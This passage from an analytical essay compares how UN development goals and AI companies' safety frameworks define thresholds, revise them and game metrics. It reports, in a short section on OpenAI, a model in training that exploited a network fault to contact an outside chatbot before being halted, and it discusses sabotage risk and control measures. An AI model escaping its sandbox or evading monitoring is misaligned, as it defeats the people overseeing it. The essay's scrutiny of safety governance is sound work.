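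The model is also circular, because one of its inputs, skilled attendance at birth, was an MDG indicator. In a country with few records of deaths, an increase in attendance lowers the estimated number of deaths, even if the attendants are badly trained and just as many women die. The estimates are still useful for deciding where help is needed most, but they are poor evidence that a programme to train birth attendants saved lives.

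### How the UN grades SDG indicators

The IAEG-SDGs sorts indicators into tiers. A Tier I indicator has an established method, and in every region where it is relevant, at least half of the countries, home to at least half of the population, regularly produce data. A Tier II indicator has a method but not enough regular data. Tier III was for indicators with no agreed method, so nobody could produce comparable figures.

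In 2016, 39 per cent of the indicators were in Tier III and 36 per cent in Tier I. By March 2020, Tier III was empty because custodian agencies had developed many of the missing methods and the expert group had replaced or deleted some indicators. By 2022 about two thirds were in Tier I, so most of the remaining third still lacked regular data from enough countries.

The group can also downgrade an indicator, as it did with the one for reading and mathematics in the second and third years of school. World Education Blog (2024) reports that the available data covered 20 per cent of countries and 16 per cent of the population. The Global Partnership for Education's *Statement on the downgrade of SDG 4.1.1a to a Tier 2 indicator* warned that the UN might remove the indicator if coverage did not improve by 2025. UNESCO's statistics institute, the indicator's custodian, then planned to accept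 results from more of the existing reading tests. After that, the indicator seemed safe, according to Devex's *An SDG indicator on education is safe but the fight isn't over*, although some testing organisations in poorer countries accused the institute of ignoring their expertise. The indicator was still on the UN's list in 2026.

Removing the indicator would have made the SDG data look more complete and given governments less reason to find out whether seven-year-olds can read. The tiers grade only an indicator's method and data, not how well it represents its goal. The old water indicator had a clear method and plenty of data, so it would probably have earned Tier I. The maternal mortality ratio is in Tier I, although its values for many countries depend heavily on a model.

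An indicator can also narrow the goal itself. *The Power of Numbers* (Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Alicia Ely Yamin and Joshua Greenstein, 2014) argues this from case studies of individual MDGs. Governments agreed on a broad programme of sexual and reproductive health and rights in Cairo in 1994, but the original MDGs reduced it to a target for maternal mortality. The only target for gender equality concerned the ratio of girls to boys in education. Parts of the original agendas that had no number received less attention, and people came to think of development as a set of basic needs that services could meet. Simple numbers also helped make the MDGs memorable, so a fuller list might have had less influence.

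AI companies risk narrowing their goals in a similar way when, like OpenAI, they closely track only the risks they can measure.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

The quick tests that companies use for biological weapons skills resemble the category of improved water. Bain and colleagues expected few unimproved sources to be safe, whereas an improved source might or might not be. A model that fails basic virology questions after good elicitation probably can't help much with a weapon. One that passes might or might not be able to, so the tests were most useful while models were failing them.

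By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

Bayes' rule shows why a pass has become less informative. Suppose that before testing a model, evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes. If harmless models pass with probability $q$, then after a pass the chance that the model is dangerous is

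$$ \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8q}. $$

This is 71 per cent when one harmless model in ten passes, but it falls to 22 per cent when nine in ten pass, in which case the evaluators have learned almost nothing.

Harder questions would help only if they tested the abilities that limit real attackers. A model could know more about virology than any expert and still be unable to teach a novice to keep cells alive. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold is one of the field's open questions.

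### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. The company's description of it fits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund that study. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

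The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

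The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent), though chance could plausibly explain that difference.

So few people finished that the data are compatible with AI dividing the completion rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6, so these results don't show that AI was useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

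They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group reached the step. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, though it rarely helped them finish.

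The participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models. In Anthropic's planning exercise, people with that model had scored more than twice as high as those without it. The tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that AI helps novices more with planning than with laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

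Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined attacker might use the models better, but would also face problems the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

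Anthropic's threshold requires that a model can "significantly help" novices, but Anthropic has not said how large an increase in success would show this. Even if researchers knew from a perfect trial that the true figure was exactly 1.4, people could still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Each MDG target at least had an agreed number to compare the estimate with.

### Defining automated AI research

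Anthropic has put numbers into its threshold for automated AI research, but has struggled to settle on what they should measure. A model that could do the company's research might speed up AI development enough to bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic's policy changelog and its log of updates record how the definition developed.

| Date | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No separate threshold for AI research; the nearest one concerned a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help |
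| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research, or can dramatically speed up "effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | The same, with the doubling measured in AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity |
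| July 2026 | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, the effective increase is ninefold. At double the rate of progress, a year would bring two years' growth, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less growth than this, because research also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take.

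Under the 2025 definition, Anthropic had to judge whether a model could do a particular job. Under the newer definitions, it also considers whether AI progress has accelerated, which is closer to the danger but harder to establish in time. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. By the time a doubling of the pace is clear in the data, the models that caused it may have been in use for months. Anthropic partly allows for this by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones.

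Anthropic must also judge why progress sped up, since hiring more people or buying more chips could have the same effect. Researchers faced the same problem with the MDGs. Anthropic requires only that automation be a plausible cause of much of the doubling in pace, which is sensible when waiting for certainty would mean acting too late.

The July revision also covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and that AI tools keep it constant. AI has then doubled the pace compared with no AI, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing AI progress and a constant pace is no sign of that. The models in this example would already be doing a great deal of the research, though. If the cause of the slowdown went away, such as a chip shortage, progress could speed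 up quickly without any new capability. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Before Anthropic rewrote the policy, it relied partly on its own staff's judgement. In February 2026, it surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The system card reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

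The staff know the work and have used the model on it, so their opinions are useful evidence. But 16 people is a small sample, and a positive answer would burden their employer. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. Newer tools may well save time, but their users' impressions are weak evidence of how much.

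### Treating a threshold as crossed when in doubt

When a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can act as if the model has. Anthropic moved towards this rule in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. It used the rule for biology in 2025, and OpenAI later used it for Astra.

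Suppose testers could score dangerous capability on a scale where the threshold is 50, and that their readings vary around a model's true level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company acts only on readings of 50 or more, it will often miss a model that is slightly over the line. If it acts on any reading of 40 or more, it will miss a model whose true level is 54 with probability

$$ \Phi\left(\frac{40 - 54}{5}\right) = \Phi(-2.8) \approx 0.003, $$

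where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The cost is that the company will also restrict many models that are below the threshold, including one at 42 about 66 per cent of the time.

| Tests and rule | Chance of missing a model at 54 | Chance of restricting a model at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 5 points, act at 50 | 21% | 5% |
| Error of 5 points, act at 40 | 0.3% | 66% |
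| As above, but readings are 10 points too low on average | 21% | 5% |
| Error of 2 points, act at 46 | Under 0.01% | 2% |

Weak elicitation can cancel the benefit of the safety margin. If testers consistently fail to draw out 10 points of ability, acting at a score of 40 is no safer than acting at 50 with unbiased tests. The margin protects against random error, but it protects against bias only if the company widens it to allow for that bias.

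The rule's main attraction is that it gives the company a reason to improve its tests. As the last row shows, more precise tests let the company use a narrower margin and restrict fewer harmless models. If it acted only on proof that a model was dangerous, it would benefit from poor tests.

That incentive depends on the company being honest about its uncertainty, and no company can yet put its thresholds and errors on a scale like this. Anthropic's first policy did specify a margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of a threshold. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science was not good enough to determine how large the margin should be. Since then, Anthropic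 has relied on judgement to decide when a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

The rule is easiest to follow when the safeguards are affordable. Once Anthropic had built its filters for biology, it could apply them to another model whose capabilities were uncertain at relatively little cost. But outsiders will find a precautionary declaration that a threshold has been crossed less persuasive than proof.

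Anthropic did not fully apply the rule to its AI research threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, although a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

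The July 2026 policy instead puts the burden of proof on showing that the AI research threshold has been met. Anthropic will consider it met "if we determine" that its models can replace its researchers or that progress has dramatically accelerated. Under this wording, if the evidence is too unclear for Anthropic to decide, the threshold is treated as not met.

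## What happens when definitions, baselines or dates change?

Anyone who measures something for 15 years will want to correct the measure at some point. By then they usually know whether they are on course to meet their target, and a small change can turn a likely miss into a success. Critics accused the UN of doing this twice with the first Millennium Development Goal, on poverty and hunger, although there were respectable reasons for both changes.

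### The poverty baseline

The philosopher Thomas Pogge made the first accusation in 2004, in *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal*. He traced the goal to the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, where governments promised to halve the *number* of undernourished people by 2015. In the Millennium Declaration, they promised to halve the *proportion* of people who were poor or hungry. The UN then counted progress from 1990 instead of 2000, and measured the proportion within developing countries, where the population was growing fastest. Pogge argued that each step allowed more people to remain poor in 2015.

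Suppose that 4 billion people live in developing countries in 1990 and 30 per cent of them are poor, which makes 1.2 billion. By 2015 the population has grown to 6 billion. If the poverty rate halves, the number of poor people is

$$ 0.15 \times 6 = 0.9 \text{ billion}. $$

The rate has fallen by half but the number by only a quarter. Halving the number would have meant 0.6 billion.

To see what the baseline does, suppose also that in 2000 the population was 5 billion and 25 per cent were poor, or 1.25 billion people. The number who may still be poor in 2015 then depends on both choices:

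| What has to halve | Counting from 1990 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| The number of poor people | 0.6 billion | 0.625 billion |
| The proportion who are poor | 0.9 billion | 0.75 billion |

The earlier baseline lets another 150 million people stay poor if the target is a proportion, but makes the task slightly harder if the target is a number. Pogge's two complaints therefore depend on each other. The earlier baseline eased the goal because the poverty rate had fallen during the 1990s, especially in China, and governments could count that fall towards the goal even though it happened before they made the promise.

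Counting from 1990 instead of 2000 also made the child mortality target easier to meet. Later estimates put the world rate in 2000 at 76 deaths per 1,000 births, so a two-thirds cut from that level would have meant reaching about 25 by 2015, compared with 30 for the same cut from the 1990 level.

Both choices have a reasonable defence. A proportion describes the risk that a person faces, and a population may grow partly because fewer children die. Rich countries had already chosen a proportion for their own poverty goal in 1996, so nobody invented the wording in 2001 to make the MDGs easier. The officials used 1990 as the baseline partly because they lacked data for 2000. The UN could still report absolute numbers as well, and it often did.

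For poverty, the choice did not affect the verdict. By the UN's 2015 estimates, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 1.75 billion in 1999 to 836 million in 2015, so even the number had halved from the later baseline. Pogge also disputes the World Bank's poverty line, on which these figures rest. The choice mattered a great deal for hunger. The proportion of undernourished people in developing countries fell from 23.3 to 12.9 per cent, and the UN said the target was almost met. The number of undernourished people worldwide fell only from about 1 billion to 795 million, far short of the halving that governments had promised in Rome.

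### The hunger revision of 2012

Those hunger figures come from a method that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) revised in 2012, three years before the deadline. FAO estimates the proportion of people whose usual food intake provides less energy than they need. If $f(x)$ is the distribution of daily energy intake across a population and $r$ is the minimum requirement, the proportion undernourished is

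$$ U = \int_0^r f(x)\,dx. $$

FAO gets the distribution's average mainly from national food supply figures and its spread mainly from household surveys. The requirement depends on people's age, sex and height.

The result is sensitive to all of these. If intake follows a normal curve with a mean of 2,500 kilocalories and a standard deviation of 600, 12.2 per cent of people count as undernourished under a requirement of 1,800. Lowering the requirement by 50 kilocalories reduces that to 10.6 per cent. In a country of 100 million, this would remove 1.6 million people from the count with no change in what they eat.

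In 2012 FAO updated its data on population, food supply and body height, changed the shape of the curve it used to model food consumption, and for the first time subtracted food lost between wholesalers and shops. It then recalculated its estimates of undernourishment back to 1990. The old estimates rose from about 850 million people in the early 1990s to over a billion in 2009, then fell to 925 million in 2010. The new ones fell from a billion in the early 1990s to 868 million in 2010–12.

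Under the old method, the rate in developing countries had fallen from 20 to 16 per cent by 2010, 40 per cent of the way to the target of 10 per cent. Under the new method, it had fallen from 23.2 to 14.9 per cent, 72 per cent of the way to a target of 11.6 per cent. Most people would call progress badly off track by the old figures and the target within reach by the new ones.

In *How We Count Hunger Matters* (2013), Frances Moore Lappé, Jennifer Clapp and colleagues, including Pogge, criticised the new figures. FAO's calorie requirement assumes a sedentary life, though many poor people do heavy physical work. With a requirement for normal activity, the number of hungry people would be well over a billion. The method also counts only long-lasting shortages, so it may miss a family that goes hungry for three months when food prices jump. It doesn't count people who get enough calories but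 lack vitamins and protein.

On the first point, FAO answers that some people need little food and are healthy eating little, and a higher requirement would class many of them as hungry. On the second, the figure of a billion hungry people in 2009 was a projection of the financial crisis's effects, and later data suggested that food consumption in many poor countries had held up better than feared. FAO agreed that one number could not describe hunger, and it added other indicators and later a survey in which people report whether they have had to skip meals.

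It is fair to object to the indicator's sedentary requirement, but FAO also used it before 2012, so it can't explain why the trend changed. The objection about short crises is more relevant, because FAO had tried to include the 2009 shock in the old series and the new method smoothed it out. FAO's reasons look sound, and it had to recalculate the baseline to compare like with like. But the correction made the UN's record look much better just before the deadline, and it would have been easier to trust if FAO had kept publishing the old series alongside the new one until 2015.

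Large corrections are normal for this indicator. In 2020 FAO cut its estimate of the number of hungry people in 2018 from about 820 million to under 700 million, mainly because of new data on China. This time the trend still had the same direction after the revision, with hunger rising since 2014 in both versions.

### How the SDG indicators change

In the SDG system, the expert group can replace an indicator but not a target. It fixed the years of its two large reviews in advance, so a government that expected a disappointing figure couldn't bring a review forward.

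For the 2020 review, the group published its criteria in advance. It would consider a change if an indicator did not fit its target, if an important part of a target had no indicator, or if work on a method had stalled. It held an open consultation and sent the Statistical Commission 36 major changes: 14 replacements, 8 revisions, 8 additions and 6 deletions. The Commission, whose members are governments, approved them in March 2020. The reporting parties therefore still decide how the UN measures them, but no government can change the indicators alone or in private.

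Governments also left missed dates in place. About 20 of the 169 targets were due in 2020, including one to conserve at least 10 per cent of coastal and marine areas. The world conserved about 8 per cent. Governments later agreed on 30 per cent by 2030 in a separate biodiversity negotiation, but they did not rewrite the SDG target, so anyone can still see that they missed it.

### Anthropic's change log

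Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, along with a log of the changes. It also posts a copy with the edits marked for most of the small revisions. Outsiders can therefore trace how its promises have changed, as Pogge did for the poverty goal.

In October 2024, a year after the first version, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Without amending the policy, it had replaced the tasks the policy named for testing a model's autonomy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. As already described, one set of tests could not establish the required safety margin.

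For the weak elicitation, Anthropic began tracking the gaps. For the other three, it relaxed or removed the rule. The limit went from three months to six, tests no longer had to be specified in advance, and the numerical margin disappeared. One of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. (The other was that it needed to track compliance better.)

A grace period of two weeks would have covered a three-day delay. Anthropic's broader reason for doubling the interval, that frequent testing crowded out good testing, may well be right. The company had also used the three extra days to improve elicitation, and it reported a lapse that outsiders would probably never have noticed. But it loosened a limit after missing it, which makes people suspect that a company is changing the rules to suit itself.

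In the 2024 revision, Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research. It weakened its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without help, so that reaching it would lead to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's changelog explains this, but the summary on Anthropic's website calls the revision "minor updates" and mentions the new promise without the one it replaced. The revision is also one of the few small ones without a copy showing the changes.

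#### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded every sophisticated or state-compromised insider. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May.

The company argued that the biological danger at this level comes from many people getting an unguarded model, which a jailbreak that works on everything is more likely to cause than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For the AI research threshold, the worry was that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

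These are real arguments, though the first has a gap, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic's reasons for excluding more insiders would also have applied just as well in October 2024, when it specified which attackers the standard covered. It did not explain what had changed in the seven months since, or whether its defences would have met the wider standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the exclusion it contains changed what counts as adequate.

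#### The edits of 2026

After the February rewrite, which gave up the unconditional promise to pause, Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months. It edited the AI research threshold in April and July. In April, the company chose to measure the doubling in AI capabilities rather than in researchers' productivity. The threshold is harder for a model to reach on that reading, though the reading fits the original wording better. On its website, Anthropic describes the April edits as minor and says they did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

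Readers can see the larger shift only by comparing several versions. Anthropic's February rewrite dropped the lower of the two thresholds from March 2025, which covered automating entry-level research. Anthropic now writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which is roughly what it had before.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The Frontier Safety Roadmap still words this threshold differently, and its wording probably predates the edit. Under that wording, a model has to "significantly help" a team with some expertise and moderate resources, and the weapon has to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Under the current policy, the model has to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is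 enough. The threshold now seems to require a more capable model, which favours the company, but it also requires less damage.

Other edits tightened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction. But the July version also required only that at least 200 staff see the full report, rather than everyone with regular clearance. The 2026 edits that helped the company mostly concerned what counts as dangerous, while those that constrained it mostly concerned disclosure and review.

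### What happened to the Roadmap goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap has dates, so its record is easier to follow. Anthropic archives the original wording of each goal that it completes or changes significantly, and its current Roadmap lists the other goals.

| Goal | First date | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April; two specific projects replaced it |
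| Moonshot: plan for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Moonshot: verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March; no further goal followed |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as completed on 8 July; two goals later replaced it |
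| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded 10 July, retired 19 October |
| Beat outside testers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Keep central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added in October |
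| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Added 19 October, still open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added 19 October, still open |

Anthropic counts six of the seven goals that have ended as completed. The jailbreak goal has the best evidence. The company stated the test in February, before it had a result. It then compared its automated system with outsiders' submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days to do what had taken people weeks or months. But the February goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison described in October covers only biological ones. Anthropic also planned to publish the details later, so outsiders could not yet check the result.

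The postponement was fairly open too. Anthropic announced it ten days before the original date, explaining that it wanted the staff for its company-wide security goal. At the time it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had set aside the physical security part in favour of other work, which explains the word "broadly".

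Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. In February the company aimed to publish any new version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the start of the 90 days to the internal or external release of a model trained on the new version, and called this a clarification. If Anthropic revised the document on 1 January and released the model on 1 May, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 July.

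The goal also included regular checks of training data and a thorough effort to find flaws in Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. Eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic reported that it had stopped running the data checks routinely, because they found nothing its other reviews had missed, and that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals work best.

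Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this publicly, but the archive lists the goal as "retired", when a plain grade would have been "partly met". Retiring it also leaves a gap in the plan. Anthropic thinks that models able to automate top-level research could arrive as soon as early 2027, and the Roadmap still lists consistent work on upholding the constitution among the things Anthropic expects to have accomplished by then. For now, the only part of the goal that remains is the promise to update the public document.

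### OpenAI's framework after Astra

OpenAI's April 2025 revision changed what its safeguards have to achieve. The 2023 version required a rating of medium or lower before release, while the 2025 version requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI makes the judgment in both cases. Ratings can be compared from one model to the next, but OpenAI's reading of "sufficiently" can change without any edit to the text.

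The threshold that Astra crossed was at least old. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework dates back to 2023, long before OpenAI had a model near the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. OpenAI was right to judge Astra under the existing threshold instead of waiting for the new version, although the next model with similar abilities may face different rules.

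OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement by early December. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes its practices at three stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. When staff begin to use the model for ordinary work, alignment and automatic filters matter more. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

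The company also introduced a new figure. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The figure OpenAI published in August was the 30 minutes staff had to establish that one of the most serious alerts was false; otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, a model in training found a fault in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If most of that time went on deciding what to do, a 35-second switch would have saved little time. OpenAI has since made the system halt a job automatically when it detects internet access, so nobody has to decide in that case. For other worrying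 behaviour, outsiders would learn more from the time between the behaviour and the halt than from the time between the order to stop and the halt.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the new framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) states that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains. The company intends to involve outside organisations in the revision, but in August it did not name them or say how much influence they would have.

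Laws may make quiet edits harder. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that rules in California, New York and the European Union have built on company frameworks. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. But OpenAI and Anthropic both keep separate documents for legal compliance, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A company could therefore revise the thresholds it uses for its own decisions without changing its legal document, and it is uncertain whether the California rule would apply.

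### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

Holden Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy. No sensible company would give up that right while the science is changing. To judge a revision, it helps to know whether the people who made it already knew the result it would affect, whether they reported both the old and the new measure, and who approved it.

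| Change | Did they know the result? | Old and new reported together? | Who approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty baseline, 2001 | Partly, since the 1990s were over | Often, for numbers and proportions | UN officials |
| Hunger method, 2012 | Largely | Recalculated to 1990, but the old series stopped | FAO |
| SDG indicators, 2020 | Yes for some, but the date was fixed first | Both lists are public | The UN Statistical Commission |
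| Anthropic's testing interval, 2024 | Yes | Yes, it disclosed the overrun | Anthropic's board |
| Insider exclusion, 2025 | Probably | No | Anthropic's board |
| AI research threshold, April and July 2026 | Partly | Old wording public, but no result under it | Anthropic's board |
| Retiring the constitution goal, 2026 | Yes | It described what it had and hadn't done | No outside approval required |

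Timing is the weakest of the three tests when used alone, because the party making a promise nearly always knows more about its prospects than outsiders do. Anthropic excluded insiders from the ASL-3 standard before activating it, so it technically changed the standard before it had to meet it, but it must have had a good idea of what its defences could stop. A review date fixed years ahead gives better protection, because the timing of a change is then not evidence of what the party knew.

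Approval is a weaker check when the approver has a stake in the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve the changes after consulting the Trust, which is a real check, but everyone involved is part of the company's own governance. FAO has a stake in showing that the fight against hunger works, although it isn't a government with a hunger target to meet.

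The direction of many revisions taken together is also revealing. If honest corrections were equally likely to help or hurt the reporter, at least eight out of ten would help only about 5 per cent of the time:

$$ \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.055. $$

Honest corrections may mostly loosen a policy, since a first version written under great uncertainty may be too strict throughout. But an organization earns some trust if it sometimes accepts unwelcome corrections. In 2008 the World Bank revised its poverty figures using better price data and raised its count of extremely poor people from under a billion to about 1.4 billion. Anthropic's log also contains unwelcome changes, such as the thresholds it added in 2024 and 2025, although few of the unwelcome changes in 2026 affected thresholds.

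Reporting results under both the old and new definitions is the easiest test to pass and the hardest to fake. When Anthropic changes a threshold, it could state in its next Risk Report whether any current model would have crossed the previous version. For AI research, it would say whether a model can already do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the company's own question in March 2025. If the answer is yes, the new definition may still be better, but readers would know that the change had affected whether the model crossed the threshold.

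## How do reporters distort the numbers?

A government or company can distort a result without changing the definition, either by changing what it does or by changing what it records. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studied both kinds of distortion in England's National Health Service, where the government of the early 2000s graded hospitals and ambulance services against published targets. Managers of poorly graded services risked losing their jobs. The paper takes three patterns of gaming from the history of Soviet planning: holding back performance, clustering at the cut-off, and neglecting whatever has no target.

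### Three kinds of gaming

Soviet planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output, so a factory director who far exceeded the plan would face a much harder one the next year. A prudent director therefore beat the plan by only about 5 per cent. The MDGs gave governments little reason to hold back, because the UN set the target levels once for 15 years. The SDG target for child deaths is also the same for every country, however well it did before 2015. Anthropic may have more reason to hold back on its Roadmap goals, because it writes new ones every few months, and if it far exceeds one, outsiders will expect more of the next.

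Crowding happens when a target measures only whether performance passes a cut-off. Those just below the cut-off have a reason to improve, while those well above it can let their performance slip. The MDG poverty target had such a cut-off, the poverty line. For $5,000 a day, a government could lift 100,000 people over the line if each was 5 cents short, or 10,000 people if each was 50 cents short. Helping the first group improves the indicator ten times as much, although the second group is poorer. This example doesn't show whether any particular government acted on the incentive.

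Neglect of unmeasured work is easier to illustrate with examples from development. The MDG water indicator rewarded building new wells and pipes but not keeping old ones clean, and the enrolment indicator rewarded filling classrooms whether or not the pupils learned to read. One English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

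Preventing all of these distortions at once is hard. Targets based on past performance reduce crowding but encourage holding back, and a single target for everyone does the reverse.

Bevan and Hood use "gaming" to cover changes in what people do as well as false figures. The eye hospital did see new patients sooner, whereas some ambulance services altered their records. The ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In an honest record, the number of calls tails off as response times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" longer times to less than eight minutes, and altered records could show a spike at the limit. A cluster of AI models judged barely below a threshold would be suspicious for the same reason, but each company releases too few models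 for anyone to see such a pattern.

Gaming can also accompany real improvement. In March 2003, almost no patients in England were on record as having waited more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used the English grades. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of England's improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Officially, 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this.

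### Paying for each vaccinated child

The best-known case in development involves Gavi, the vaccine alliance. From 2000, it offered poor countries $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating with the third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine, known as DTP3. Countries based these reports on administrative data, which clinics send up through district and regional offices.

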